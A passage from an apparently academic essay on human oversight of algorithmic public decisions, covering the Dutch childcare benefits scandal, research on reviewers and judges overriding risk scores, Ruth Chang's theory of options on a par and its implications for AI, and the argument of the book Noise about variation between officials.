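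From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare allowances, often after treating them as fraudsters. Many owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary committee published its findings in *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Most of the harm came from a rule and the people who applied it, though software was also involved. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, mentions the scandal as a controversy about automated decision-making.

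Under the rule, a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of childcare costs lost the entire allowance. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €10,000 in a year, of which the state paid €8,000 and she was to pay €2,000. If she could prove paying only €1,500, the authority could reclaim all €8,000. A proportionate rule would have covered 80 percent of the €9,500 she could account for, so she would have kept €7,600 and repaid €400.

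Parliament was partly to blame, because its 2005 law was strict about repayment and had no general exception for hardship until 2020. But the law did not clearly require officials to take back everything. Officials read it that way, and the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, agreed for years. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the authority could reduce an allowance in proportion. Officials and judges therefore had more discretion than they thought, or than they were willing to use.

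Officials also made things worse by stopping the allowances of a childminding agency's customers as a group when they suspected the agency of fraud. They refused normal payment plans to parents whom they accused, often on thin evidence, of intent or gross negligence. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in an internal memo that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her advice. Palmen had exercised the judgement that people hope for from a human in the loop, but she had no authority to change the decisions.

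Separately, from 2013 the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for their risk of errors or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why an application had received a high score.

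If the authority had picked applications at random, it would not have singled out foreigners, but a mother who was €500 short would still have owed €8,000. The affair is good evidence against rules with no exception for hardship. It is also evidence that we can't assume people will make exceptions when a rule is cruel, since for more than a decade most of the officials and judges who saw these files did not.

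### What reviewers do with a score

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that require such oversight. Green found evidence that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them, such as noticing a model's mistakes or giving its advice the right weight. He also found that by promising oversight, the policies make it easier for governments to use faulty algorithms and then blame the person overseeing them. He wanted agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works, before the public approves its use.

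Clerks in Polish job centres mostly just signed off on a computer's decisions. From 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The clerks had little time, some worried about what their superiors would say, and many thought the computer was more objective than they were.

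Reviewers in Allegheny County did better. For a time, a technical fault made the screening tool show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and overriding the tool could require a supervisor's approval. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues later calculated that following the tool alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the investigation rates for black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 percent.

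These workers had information that the tool lacked, including what the caller had just told them. Many judges also have extra information, but they do not always use it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 10 percent of the judges were better than the algorithm at predicting who would misbehave if released, but 90 percent were worse, and most did no better than chance.

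A judge who departs from a score may have a good reason that such a comparison misses. Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain nonviolent crimes, to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, using the state's court records. The scores led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

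One reason was that judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores suggested. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises a risk score. Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin estimated that age accounted for about 60 percent of one widely used score for violent crime. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because an impulsive nineteen-year-old seems less to blame than a forty-year-old who commits the same burglary. The judge has to weigh blame against danger, as the Australian judges did when they considered Robert Veen's brain damage.

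Suppose a judge gives the nineteen-year-old probation and he burgles another house. A researcher who measures judges only by reoffending will count this as a mistake, but the judge may have known the risk and thought the young man did not deserve prison. Stevenson and Doleac concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges predict badly.

It is difficult to tell from decisions alone whether they reflect a value or an error. Judges might underestimate how often young people reoffend. This is less likely in Virginia, where judges saw the score, although they may not have believed it. It also helps to ask whether judges would defend a pattern openly, as they do leniency towards the young. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a recommendation of release without money bail for black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate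 risk, and few judges would openly defend this difference.

Even if Virginia's judges were right to be lenient with young offenders, it does not follow that each judge must be free to decide. The state could remove age from the score or tell judges to subtract something for it. Every nineteen-year-old would then get the same leniency, whichever judge he gets, and the legislature would have learned from the judges' departures what its rule had left out.

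In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared judges with a machine more directly. They gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. Newer models might behave differently, and 31 judges is a small group. But people who want human judges because they respond to the person in front of them have to accept that this includes responding to how likeable the person is.

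### What people object to

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of Americans said it was unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions. Bigman and Gray looked for the reasons in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), a set of nine studies. They asked participants whether a person or a machine should make driving, legal, medical and military decisions that put lives or liberty at stake. Participants preferred a person, even when they learned that the machine's decision had turned out well. This seemed to be mainly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They minded less if the machine only advised a person, or if the researchers described it as more expert or more capable of feeling, but the aversion was hard to remove completely.

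Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels found a different reason in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (2022). People expect an algorithm to maximise some measured outcome, and they dislike that way of making moral trade-offs. In the last study, participants also objected to human employees whose company had trained them to maximise outcomes. This suggests that some of the hostility to machines is a dislike of maximising outcomes, which people would dislike just as much in an official.

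People in court have a more specific reason to want a human judge, which is the chance to be heard. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Participants read about a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a criminal sentence, decided by a human or an AI system, and rated the human proceedings fairer. The gap shrank if the AI system held a hearing and its decisions were easy to understand. Participants saw some AI proceedings with these features as no less fair than human proceedings without them. Their preference for human judges had more to do with accuracy and thoroughness than with whether the judge would understand the person's point of view.

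More recent studies are mixed, and suggest that people may like a machine's reasoning and still not want it to decide. In 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett published four studies of moral advice with 2,604 participants. People trusted an AI adviser less than a human one and expected it to give utilitarian advice, which they also disliked from humans. These results broadly support Bigman and Gray as well as Dietvorst and Bartels. Even participants who agreed with the AI adviser expected to disagree with it more in future. The same year, however, Danica Dillion, Gray and colleagues reported that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and correct than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

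None of this proves that it is wrong for machines to settle open value conflicts. If people prefer human judges because they think them more accurate, that reason fails wherever a machine is more accurate. If they object to maximising, a machine could follow a rule that does not maximise. The philosophical argument covers only choices where the reasons leave the answer open, and most of the experiments did not include such choices. People can also be wrong about who should have authority over them, as many were when they distrusted women as judges.

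Their attitudes still matter to a public office. If the girl's parents think nobody considered their daughter, they may hide her next injury instead of asking for help. The office would have to take that into account even if it were sure its rule was fair.

### Signing and deciding

The office might keep its scoring rule and have Hughes review every removal. Her working conditions would then determine whether she takes responsibility for each removal or merely signs it. European regulators made a similar point in their guidance on Article 22, which requires a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

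Hughes first needs time. Suppose sixty children a week score 15 or more, and a proper review, including a visit and a call to the school, takes five hours. That is 300 hours a week, or eight officers working 37.5 hours each. If Hughes has to do it alone, she has about 37 minutes per child and will probably approve whatever result the computer gives. If the office knew this and still told parents that an officer had decided, it would be doing something close to agency laundering, except that it would be shifting responsibility onto a person instead of a machine.

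Hughes also needs to know which facts produced the score, which the Dutch officials did not know. Goetze thinks organisations should replace a system if nobody can explain its decisions. Even with an explanation, Hughes can do little more than repeat the computer's calculation if she sees only the database. She also needs information the computer did not have, and getting it usually means talking to the family.

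Hughes must be able to depart from the score without harming her career. Sandra Palmen could write a memo but not change a decision. Some of the Polish clerks were allowed to change decisions but were afraid to. If the director counts every departure as an error, as some researchers do with judges, Hughes will soon stop departing from the score.

Finally, Hughes should have to give reasons whether or not she agrees with the computer. Many offices ask for reasons only when someone overrides a recommendation, which makes it easier to agree than to disagree. California's bill is better on this point because it would require a human to corroborate a dismissal that rests mainly on an automated system. Hughes's reasons should also respond to what the parents told her. If the mother has explained that the grandmother lives two streets away, for example, Hughes should address that rather than just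 write "Score confirmed."

*Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues that an organisation's internal rules for holding its members to account can bring moral benefits that everyday praise and blame cannot.

With Price reviewing half of the files, some families in the same circumstances would again get different decisions. The written reasons would not remove this drawback, but they would let the director see where the two officers differ and ask them about it. If both keep leaving children at home because a grandparent lives nearby, she can add a field for grandparents to the database.

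## From 2021: whether machines can settle choices between options on a par

Adding a field to the database helps if the officers had information that the computer lacked, but not if everyone has the same facts and those facts favour neither care nor home. Ruth Chang thinks many hard choices are like this because the options are on a par. If Bryce Goodman was right in 2021 that AI cannot and should not settle such choices, the invented child-protection office will still need Hughes and Price however much data it collects.

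### The small-improvement argument

Chang's main example in *Hard Choices* is about desserts, because people have authority over how things taste to them. A woman tries apple pie and lemon sorbet, and neither tastes better to her. Then she tries the pie with whipped cream. In the argument that follows, V is whatever matters in the choice, which here is how good the desserts taste to her now.

1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet with respect to V.
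2. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie with respect to V.
3. The pie with cream is not better than the sorbet with respect to V.
4. So the pie and the sorbet are not equally good. If they were, the sorbet could replace the plain pie in line 2, and the pie with cream would be better than the sorbet, which contradicts line 3.
5. So the pie is not better than the sorbet, worse than it or equally good.

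V has to stay the same throughout. Otherwise someone could "improve" the pie by hiding a dollar under the plate, which would make the offer more attractive without making the pie tastier. If the woman can hardly taste the difference in line 2, Chang adds more cream until she can.

Line 5 leaves open whether the two desserts are comparable at all. Chang argues that such things are comparable, using an imaginary, very bad composer called Talentlessi. Laitinen and Sahlgren explain in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so people can compare a sculptor with a composer. But this does not show that they can compare Michelangelo with Mozart. To show that, Chang imagined in an earlier paper that Talentlessi improves a little at a time until he is as good as Mozart. She thinks that no small improvement could make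 him incomparable with Michelangelo if he was comparable before. The same kind of reasoning seems to prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains someone removes, so it is hard to know how far to trust such reasoning.

In *Hard Choices*, the difference in value between two comparable options can favour one of them or neither, and its size can be zero or more than zero. Each combination calls for a different response:

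| How the options relate | Does the difference favour one? | Is its size zero? | What a rational person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | No | Chooses it |
| Equally good | No | Yes | Picks either, for example by tossing a coin |
| On a par | No | No | Commits to one, or drifts into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | – | Selects one without the guidance of reason |

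Options are on a par when they are very different in kind but belong to the same neighbourhood of value. Two essays that both deserve a B, for example, may be on a par. Unlike equality, parity is not transitive. A pie with cream can be on a par with a sorbet, and the sorbet on a par with a plain pie, even though the pie with cream is better than the plain pie.

### Commitment, drifting and coins

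Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. Given reasons come from facts outside a person's will, such as the salary that a legal career would bring. Will-based reasons come from the person's own commitment. Someone whose given reasons for law and philosophy are on a par can commit to the financial security of law. That security becomes a further reason for her to be a lawyer, which may be enough to settle the choice. A friend in a similar position could commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and have most reason to become a philosopher. Given reasons limit what a commitment can do, so nobody can create a sufficient reason for murder by committing to it.

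This resembles integrity, since the person stands behind what she chooses. It differs from a promise because nobody else has to accept her commitment and she can withdraw it the next moment.

People can also drift into an option instead of committing to it. They choose it intentionally but without putting themselves behind it, perhaps because it is easiest or will please their parents. Chang thinks drifting is rational too, and that many law students ended up in law school this way.

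If drifting is rational, it is puzzling that Chang rules out tossing a coin when options are on a par. Her reason seems to be that tossing a coin suits options that don't differ in value, or options that we cannot rank by reasoning at all. Options on a par do differ in value, and someone who tosses a coin ignores that difference. A drifter at least chooses an option for something that counts in its favour.

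The ban concerns only how the options relate to each other, so Chang allows for other reasons to use a coin, such as being in a hurry. A hospital that draws lots between two patients to avoid favouritism probably has such a reason. There can also be separate reasons against a coin. Chang (2025) points out in a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, that judges, for instance, have a duty not to decide cases arbitrarily. Wang (2026) rejects the general ban in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. He finds it hard to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona but sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin, and it is difficult to say what he would be getting wrong.

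### Why a single number cannot represent parity

Engineers train a machine-learning system by giving it an objective function, which scores its results with a single number, and adjusting the system until the score improves. Goodman points out that one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. Suppose the plain pie scores 6. Since the sorbet is neither better nor worse, it must also score 6. The pie with cream must score higher than the plain pie, say 6.1. But then it also scores higher than the sorbet, which contradicts line 3, and any other choice of numbers leads to the same contradiction.

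Goodman raises the same problem for machines that learn people's values by watching what they do, an approach proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If Alice takes the pie, such a machine will infer that she thinks it is at least as good as the sorbet, but she may think that they are on a par. Wang adds that a man who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it while deliberating, and a record of his trip does not show which.

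A child-protection office would have this difficulty if it trained a model on its officers' past decisions. Some removals in the files would be clear cases. In others, Hughes might have committed herself to safety, or just done what she usually does. The model would treat them all as evidence of how much safety is worth.

### A conflict between measures of fairness

Goodman's main example is a program that recommends job applicants and is supposed to be fair to women and men. Its designers must first define fairness. Goodman cites a survey that found more than twenty definitions, and a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that several attractive fairness conditions cannot, in general, all hold at once.

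An invented example from child protection shows how such a conflict arises. Suppose the office uses a program to flag children who will be seriously injured if they stay at home. It covers two towns, each with 600 referred children. In the first town, 50 percent of these children would be injured, and in the second, 20 percent. The program seems to treat the towns alike because, in both, it misses 30 percent of the children who would be injured, and 60 percent of the children it flags would be injured.

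| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Children who would be injured | 300 | 120 |
| Of these, children the program flags | 210 | 84 |
| All children it flags | 350 | 140 |
| Safe children it flags | 140 | 56 |
| All safe children | 300 | 480 |
| Share of safe children it flags | 47% | 12% |

A safe child in the first town is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as a safe child in the second. A general formula explains this. If p is the share of children who would be injured, q the share of flags that are correct and m the share of injured children the program misses, then the share of safe children it flags is

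p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q × (1 − m).

In both towns q is 0.6 and m is 0.3, so only the first part differs, at 1 in the first town and 0.25 in the second. The office could make the error rates for safe children equal by flagging 224 safe children in the second town instead of 56, but then only 27 percent of the flags there would be correct. The conflict disappears only if the towns have the same share of children in danger or the program makes perfect predictions.

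Goodman concludes that some measures of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one. This goes further than the arithmetic, which shows only that the office cannot have everything it wants; one measure might still matter more. If missing a child who is about to be injured is much worse than investigating a safe family, the office should probably care most about misses. Goodman also relies on reasonable people's disagreement about what fairness is, but each of them might think that one measure is clearly better.

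Even if the measures are on a par, Goodman's argument is mainly about who should choose between them. He accepts that once people have committed to a measure, engineers can build it into a system. The director could therefore choose a measure, defend it and let the computer apply it to every family. His argument would count against her if she merely used the measure that came with the software. He thinks drifting is seriously wrong when the stakes are high, and cites Hannah Arendt's remark that the true moral issue under the Nazis arose with people who went along without conviction.

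### Using a range of weights

Goodman discusses systems that maximise one number, but engineers also use Pareto optimisation, in which a program keeps all the options on the frontier, like the eight bullets in Denver. Wang shows that Pareto optimisation does not identify hard choices either. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both stay on the list, since neither is better in every respect, but nobody finds that choice hard. He calls the inability of current AI agents to recognise hard choices the Identification Problem.

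A program's uncertainty does not show that two options are on a par, because a model that gives each a probability of 50 percent may lack information, or the options may be equally good. Language models can generate text that calls a choice hard and explains why, but Wang thinks they are predicting what a person would say and not weighing objectives of their own. This may matter less to an office than he suggests, because a correct warning would be useful even if the choice were not hard for the model. His practical objection is more serious. To train a model to give such warnings, people would have to label examples, and most people do not distinguish options on a par from equally good ones or from options they know too little about.

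Wang's own suggestion is to use many sets of weights instead of one. In the girl's case, suppose the office scores each option from 0 to 10 for safety and for family life. Care gets 8 for safety and 4 for family life, and home gets 4 and 8. With equal weights, both average 6. If the office finds a foster carer who is also a nurse, care's safety score rises to 8.2 and its average to 6.1. A program with equal weights would then remove the girl because of the 0.2-point increase in the safety score.

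Now suppose that the office thinks any weight on safety from 0.4 to 0.6 is defensible, with the rest going to family life.

| Weight on safety | Care | Care with the nurse | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.60 | 5.68 | 6.40 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.10 | 6.00 |
| 0.6 | 6.40 | 6.52 | 5.60 |

Care with the nurse beats ordinary care at every weight, but neither beats home at every weight. So the small improvement no longer settles the choice, which is what the small-improvement argument requires. A large improvement still can settle it. If the foster home were close enough for the girl to see her mother most days, care might score 8 and 5.5 and win at every weight. A program could follow the rule "recommend an option only if it wins at every allowed weight, and otherwise report a hard choice". Wang does not claim to have tested this rule, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than using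 a single set of weights.

This answers part of Goodman's argument. He is right that one number cannot represent the pattern, but a set of numbers can, and each is easy to compute. The table would be the same under several interpretations of the pattern. Wang relies on a theory by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz in which a choice is hard when it is permissible to prefer either option. One could also say that one weight is correct but nobody knows which, or that "the girl's interests" is a vague phrase that each weight makes precise in a different way. An economist might say only that the office's preferences are incomplete.

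Chang partly concedes this in her draft. She reports that she and her collaborators are considering weights in the form of intervals, and she accepts that people could interpret the mathematics in several ways. She thinks those who see only an incomplete ranking will find it hard to explain why committing and drifting are both rational responses. She is probably right, but her argument is about what people should do after the program stops, and a program can stop in the right cases without distinguishing parity from incomparability.

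Somebody also has to choose the range of weights. Care with the nurse ranks above home whenever the weight on safety is above about 0.488. If the range began at 0.49 instead of 0.4, the program would classify this as a clear case and remove the girl. So the director would have to defend the ends of the range to the parents, much as she has to defend the line at 15.

### Returning hard choices to people

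According to Chang, if machines are to make choices for people and share their values, they should face hard choices too, and people should make those choices. Her 2025 draft, the fullest version of this proposal, gives the example of a company's program that compares two job candidates. Arun is more productive, while Bing is more creative and better in a team. The program reports that they are on a par, and the hiring committee reviews both files. If the committee commits to productivity on the company's behalf, the program increases the weight on productivity just enough to put Arun ahead and uses the new weight for later candidates.

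Chang insists that the commitment has to be real. Even a program that perfectly predicted the committee's commitment could not act on that prediction alone, because on her view the additional value exists only once people have committed. If the committee lied about its commitment, the program would treat some later hard choices as easy.

The argument for a human decider left open whether anyone can separate clear cases from open ones beforehand. Goodman saw no obvious way to do it, but Wang and Chang both offer an answer. If a program with a range of weights can do it, the office could automate the clear cases and give the rest to its officers. But the program would separate them by their recorded features. Suppose the file doesn't record that the grandmother two streets away could look after the girl in the evenings. Her help would raise the safety of home from 4 to 6, and home would then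 win at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so the choice the program reported as hard would really be clear. Missing facts could also make a hard choice look clear, and then no officer would see the file.

The proposal also leads back to a rule. Suppose that in the girl's case the director commits to safety and stops using weights of 0.5 or less. Another child then comes in for whom care scores 7 and 5, and home 5 and 7. Under the old range this was a hard choice, but under the new one care wins at every weight. The program will remove this child without a human decision in her case. That serves equal treatment from then on, but the result for the second family depends on which family came first. If the first hard case had led the director to commit to family life, the second child would have stayed at home. Chang welcomes this dependence because she thinks human values develop through commitments.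 A company can reasonably let its values develop this way, but the second child's parents might object that the order in which cases arrived should not determine whether their daughter is in care.

Wang also complains that neither Chang nor Goodman explains clearly why a machine must recognise hard choices, since people have long used ordinary programs that could not. He thinks it is often impractical, too, to return hard choices to a person. A self-driving car may meet many in one journey, and stopping to consult someone each time would be dangerous and defeat the car's purpose. Chang accepts that her approach would be slow, and replies that AI is less suitable for areas full of hard choices. This is a fair reply about foster care, where an officer can usually take a few days, but it helps little with cars, which must act at once.

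The evidence that human reviewers often approve whatever a machine recommends counts less against Chang's proposal than against most kinds of human review, because her program gives the committee two names without recommending either. The committee can still choose carelessly, for example by taking the first name on the list.

### Whether a machine could commit

Wang's second difficulty, the Resolution Problem, would remain even if machines could recognise hard choices. In his sense, an agent resolves a hard choice by starting with no preference and forming one through deliberation. A program that picks at random or goes back to a single set of weights selects an option without forming a preference in this way. People can change which option they prefer by reconsidering what they want. Wang knows of no technology that lets AI agents change their objectives in a comparable way. Some systems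 can modify their own objectives to a limited extent, but they do so under procedures that people designed for their own purposes.

He is unsure whether anyone should build a machine that could, because it might pursue aims that people do not share and its decisions would be harder to explain. But he thinks an AI agent could answer for a hard choice only if it had resolved the choice itself, because random selection breaks the connection between an agent's internal state and what it does. Few philosophers currently think AI agents should answer for anything. A public office does not need such a machine, because its officers can resolve the choices that the program returns.

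Laitinen and Sahlgren give a different reason why robots cannot commit. They compare commitments to promises, contracts and the decisions of a meeting, all of which create new reasons or duties. Creating these requires a normative power, which is the standing to change what people have reason to do. They hold that robots lack this power because robots have no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others should respect. A robot can do one thing rather than another, but this gives nobody a new reason. On this view, better software would not enable a robot to commit.

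They also doubt that people can easily commit on a robot's behalf. If its designers program it always to favour one kind of option, it will not recognise the choice as hard, and it may still face a new hard choice when the other option improves. The designers may also be the wrong people to make the commitment. In a meeting, for example, only the chair can exercise the chair's powers. Similarly, someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over an election, but he pre-empts the voters' decision rather than making it for them. An autonomous robot's choices are not its users' choices either, unless it stops and calls them.

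At the end of their paper, Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a much simpler solution is worth a closer look, in which the robot treats both options as good enough and tosses a coin. A coin toss would suit a delivery robot choosing between two routes. It would be harder to defend to the girl's mother, although Hughes's commitment might be hard to defend to her too.

### Ignorance, vagueness and continued deliberation

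Much of this depends on whether parity exists. The simplest alternative is that one option is better, or they are equal, but nobody knows which. Chang answers with cases where a person has authority over the facts. Besides the desserts, she mentions a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, and who can judge for himself which would hurt more. If neither is worse and they are not equal, something other than ignorance makes the choice hard. But nobody has this authority over the girl's interests, and Hughes and Price can both be wrong about how much she needs her mother.

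For such cases Chang relies on what she calls practical certainty, which requires more confidence when more is at stake. Someone who is fairly sure that she turned off the kitchen lights need not go home to check, but she would have to be much surer that she had not left her baby in a closed car. By the same standard, Hughes would have to be very sure that neither care nor home is better before treating them as on a par. Decisions about removing a child are therefore among those where parity is hardest to establish.

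The other main alternative is vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe John Broome's example of comparing Stonehenge with a series of churches, each slightly less impressive than the one before. The first churches are more impressive than Stonehenge, the last are less impressive, and for those in between it is indeterminate which is more impressive. On this view, the boundary between "better than" and "worse than" is vague, and there is no fourth relation between options.

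Chang objects that if hard choices were vague, people could always settle them by making the relevant concept precise in any way they liked, even by flipping a coin. She finds this absurd when the choice is where to place a child in foster care. Someone who thinks that hard choices are vague can answer that a coin flip is not an acceptable way to settle every vague boundary. For example, the end of childhood is vague, but a parliament setting the age of adulthood considers schooling, other laws and what young people can manage. Chang would call these reasons extrinsic, because they do not come from how the possible ages relate to one another as definitions, but they seem to be good enough reasons for choosing an age.

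This affects the argument for a human decider, which relied on parity to support its second premise. If hard choices are only vague, an office may still have a duty not to settle them arbitrarily, but it can fulfil that duty by adopting a rule for stated reasons, as the parliament does.

Luke Elson also thinks that hard choices are vague, and he disputes what Chang and Joseph Raz infer from them about human agency. In *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, Elson explains that, for Raz, reasons often leave people with several acceptable and incomparable options, so acting rationally normally means choosing an acceptable option rather than finding the one that the strongest reasons support. Elson replies that if it is merely indeterminate which option is best, we can keep something close to the older view that people normally do what they think they have most reason to do.

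Chang drew her conclusion from the way people deliberate. People who decide that two options are equally good usually stop thinking about them, but those who face a hard choice often keep deliberating, and this seems rational. She suggested that they do so because deliberating can create new reasons. Elson answers that it can also be rational to keep deliberating when one option already seems best. While planning a trip, he found what looked like the best travel insurance, kept searching, and then bought the policy he had found first. The extra search made him more confident and reassured him that he wasn't wasting money. For similar reasons, he inspects avocados carefully but hardly looks at bananas, because a bad avocado is a bigger loss.

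Chang could reply that Elson lacked information about insurance, whereas her own account concerns people who have all the information they need and keep deliberating. But people seldom know they have all of it. If Hughes stays late with the girl's file, she may be deciding what to stand for or looking for something she missed, and she might not be able to tell which. So her continued deliberation is weak evidence that she is creating a reason.

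### Committing on someone else's behalf

People may be able to create reasons for themselves, but most of Chang's examples concern choices about their own lives. A woman who commits to Harry over Tom and Dick will live with Harry, but if Hughes commits to safety, the girl and her mother live with the result. Hughes may then have most reason to remove the girl, but her commitment does not obviously give the mother any reason to accept the removal.

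People sometimes commit on behalf of others. Parents who value music may build their daughter's childhood around it, and most of us accept this within limits, partly because they share that childhood with her. Hughes, by contrast, moves on to the next file and does not share the life of the girl in the case. Chang's hiring committee is a closer comparison, but a company may largely decide what kind of staff it wants, and neither Arun nor Bing has a right to a particular balance between productivity and creativity. The girl in Hughes's case has claims to both protection and her family, and the office is not free to value those claims however it likes.

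Laitinen and Sahlgren's comparison with a meeting suggests that the missing element is authority. A chair's ruling binds the members because of her position, even if she does not care about the outcome. Similarly, if the law gives the director power to settle open cases, her decisions are valid whether or not she has put herself behind them. If the law does not give her this power, she cannot gain it by being sincere. A director who has the power can also use it to adopt a rule.

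Chang's account also allows more than a public office should. If the reasons for care and home really are on a par, drifting is rational, so Hughes could remove the girl because that is less likely to get Hughes into trouble. Hughes could also commit to safety on Monday and withdraw the commitment on Tuesday, when the next family comes in. Price could commit to family life throughout. Chang accepts such differences, and her draft suggests that some of the variation in foster-care placements comes from hard cases rather than error. But the girl's mother would still have lost her daughter because Hughes rather than Price took the file.

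## From 2021: consistency as fairness, and the objection to one answer everywhere

A mother who loses her daughter because Hughes took the file has a complaint that does not depend on any theory of hard choices. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein argued that such differences between officials are common, harmful and mostly unnoticed in the organisations where they occur. Critics accept much of the book's evidence but doubt that it supports fixed procedures in value conflicts. They also worry about what happens when many organisations adopt the same procedure.

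### Measuring disagreement between officials

Two of the three authors ran a "noise audit" at an insurance company, in which different employees judged identical cases. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the median difference between two underwriters' prices for the same policy was 55 percent of their average, which is about the difference between $800 and $1,400. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median difference was 43 percent. When the authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10 percent.

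*Noise* divides this variation into three kinds. Level noise occurs because some officials are generally stricter than others. Pattern noise occurs because officials react differently to particular kinds of case. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, imagines one judge who is reluctant to award disability benefits for depression but not for chronic pain, and another who is the opposite. Occasion noise is variation in one person's decisions, as when a judge is harsher because he is tired.

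One official's steady bias can add noise to the decisions of the whole office when other officials lean differently. A review of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes one judge who grants parole in 5 percent of cases and another who grants it in 95 percent of the same cases, and calls this bias. That is a fair description of each judge, but for a prisoner who does not know which judge he will get, the outcome depends largely on chance.

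The book defines noise as *unwanted* variation. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, objects that this avoids the question of what makes variation unwanted. If some judges are lenient and others are average, the definition doesn't explain why the lenient ones are the problem.

Hardly anyone would defend occasion noise. If Hughes would remove the girl on Monday but leave her at home on Thursday after a good night's sleep, the office need not accept the difference out of respect for her integrity. But if Hughes always puts safety first and Price always puts family life first, what the book calls noise includes their moral convictions. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly, "Judges should be interchangeable." Peter Winch would have denied that he and Captain Vere were interchangeable.

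### What the error formula proves

The book's argument relies on a formula for measuring errors. The mean squared error of a set of answers is the average of their squared distances from the right answer. It always equals bias squared plus noise squared. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and noise is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers are spread around their average.

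Suppose five officers forecast how many days of school the girl will miss this term, and answer 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. She misses 7. The officers' errors are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The squares are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, which average 8. Two machines make the same forecast:

| Who forecasts | Answers | Bias squared | Noise squared | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five officers | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
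| First machine | always 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second machine | always 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The first machine does much better than the officers, even though it is never exactly right and their average is. The second machine is just as consistent as the first but does slightly worse than the officers. Consistency is therefore worth having only if it does not add too much bias.

The formula applies even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the office replaces the officers with a machine that always gives their average, 7. If the right answer is *t*, the machine's error is (7 − *t*)² and the officers' error is (7 − *t*)² + 8, so the machine's error is lower by 8 whatever *t* is. An extract from the book, reprinted in Maria Shriver's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compares this to looking at the back of a shooting target. People who cannot see the bullseye can still see which team's shots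 are scattered. For the same reason, an organisation can measure and reduce noise without learning the right answers.

This result assumes that the harm of an error grows with the square of its size. If only the exact answer is useful, and the right answer is 11, one officer in five gives it and the machine never does. The result also assumes that there is a right answer, even if nobody knows it.

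Suppose the girl has gone into care, and the five officers must say how many times a month her mother should visit. They again answer 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. More visits would preserve the girl's bond with her mother but make it harder for her to settle. The officers agree about these effects and differ only in how much they care about each. Their answers are as spread out as before, but it is no longer clear which answer is right. If 7 visits is right, a machine that always says 10 has an error of 9 and the officers have an error of 8. If 10 is right, the machine has no error and the officers have an error of 17. Someone has to settle the value conflict before the formula can show whether the machine or the officers are better.

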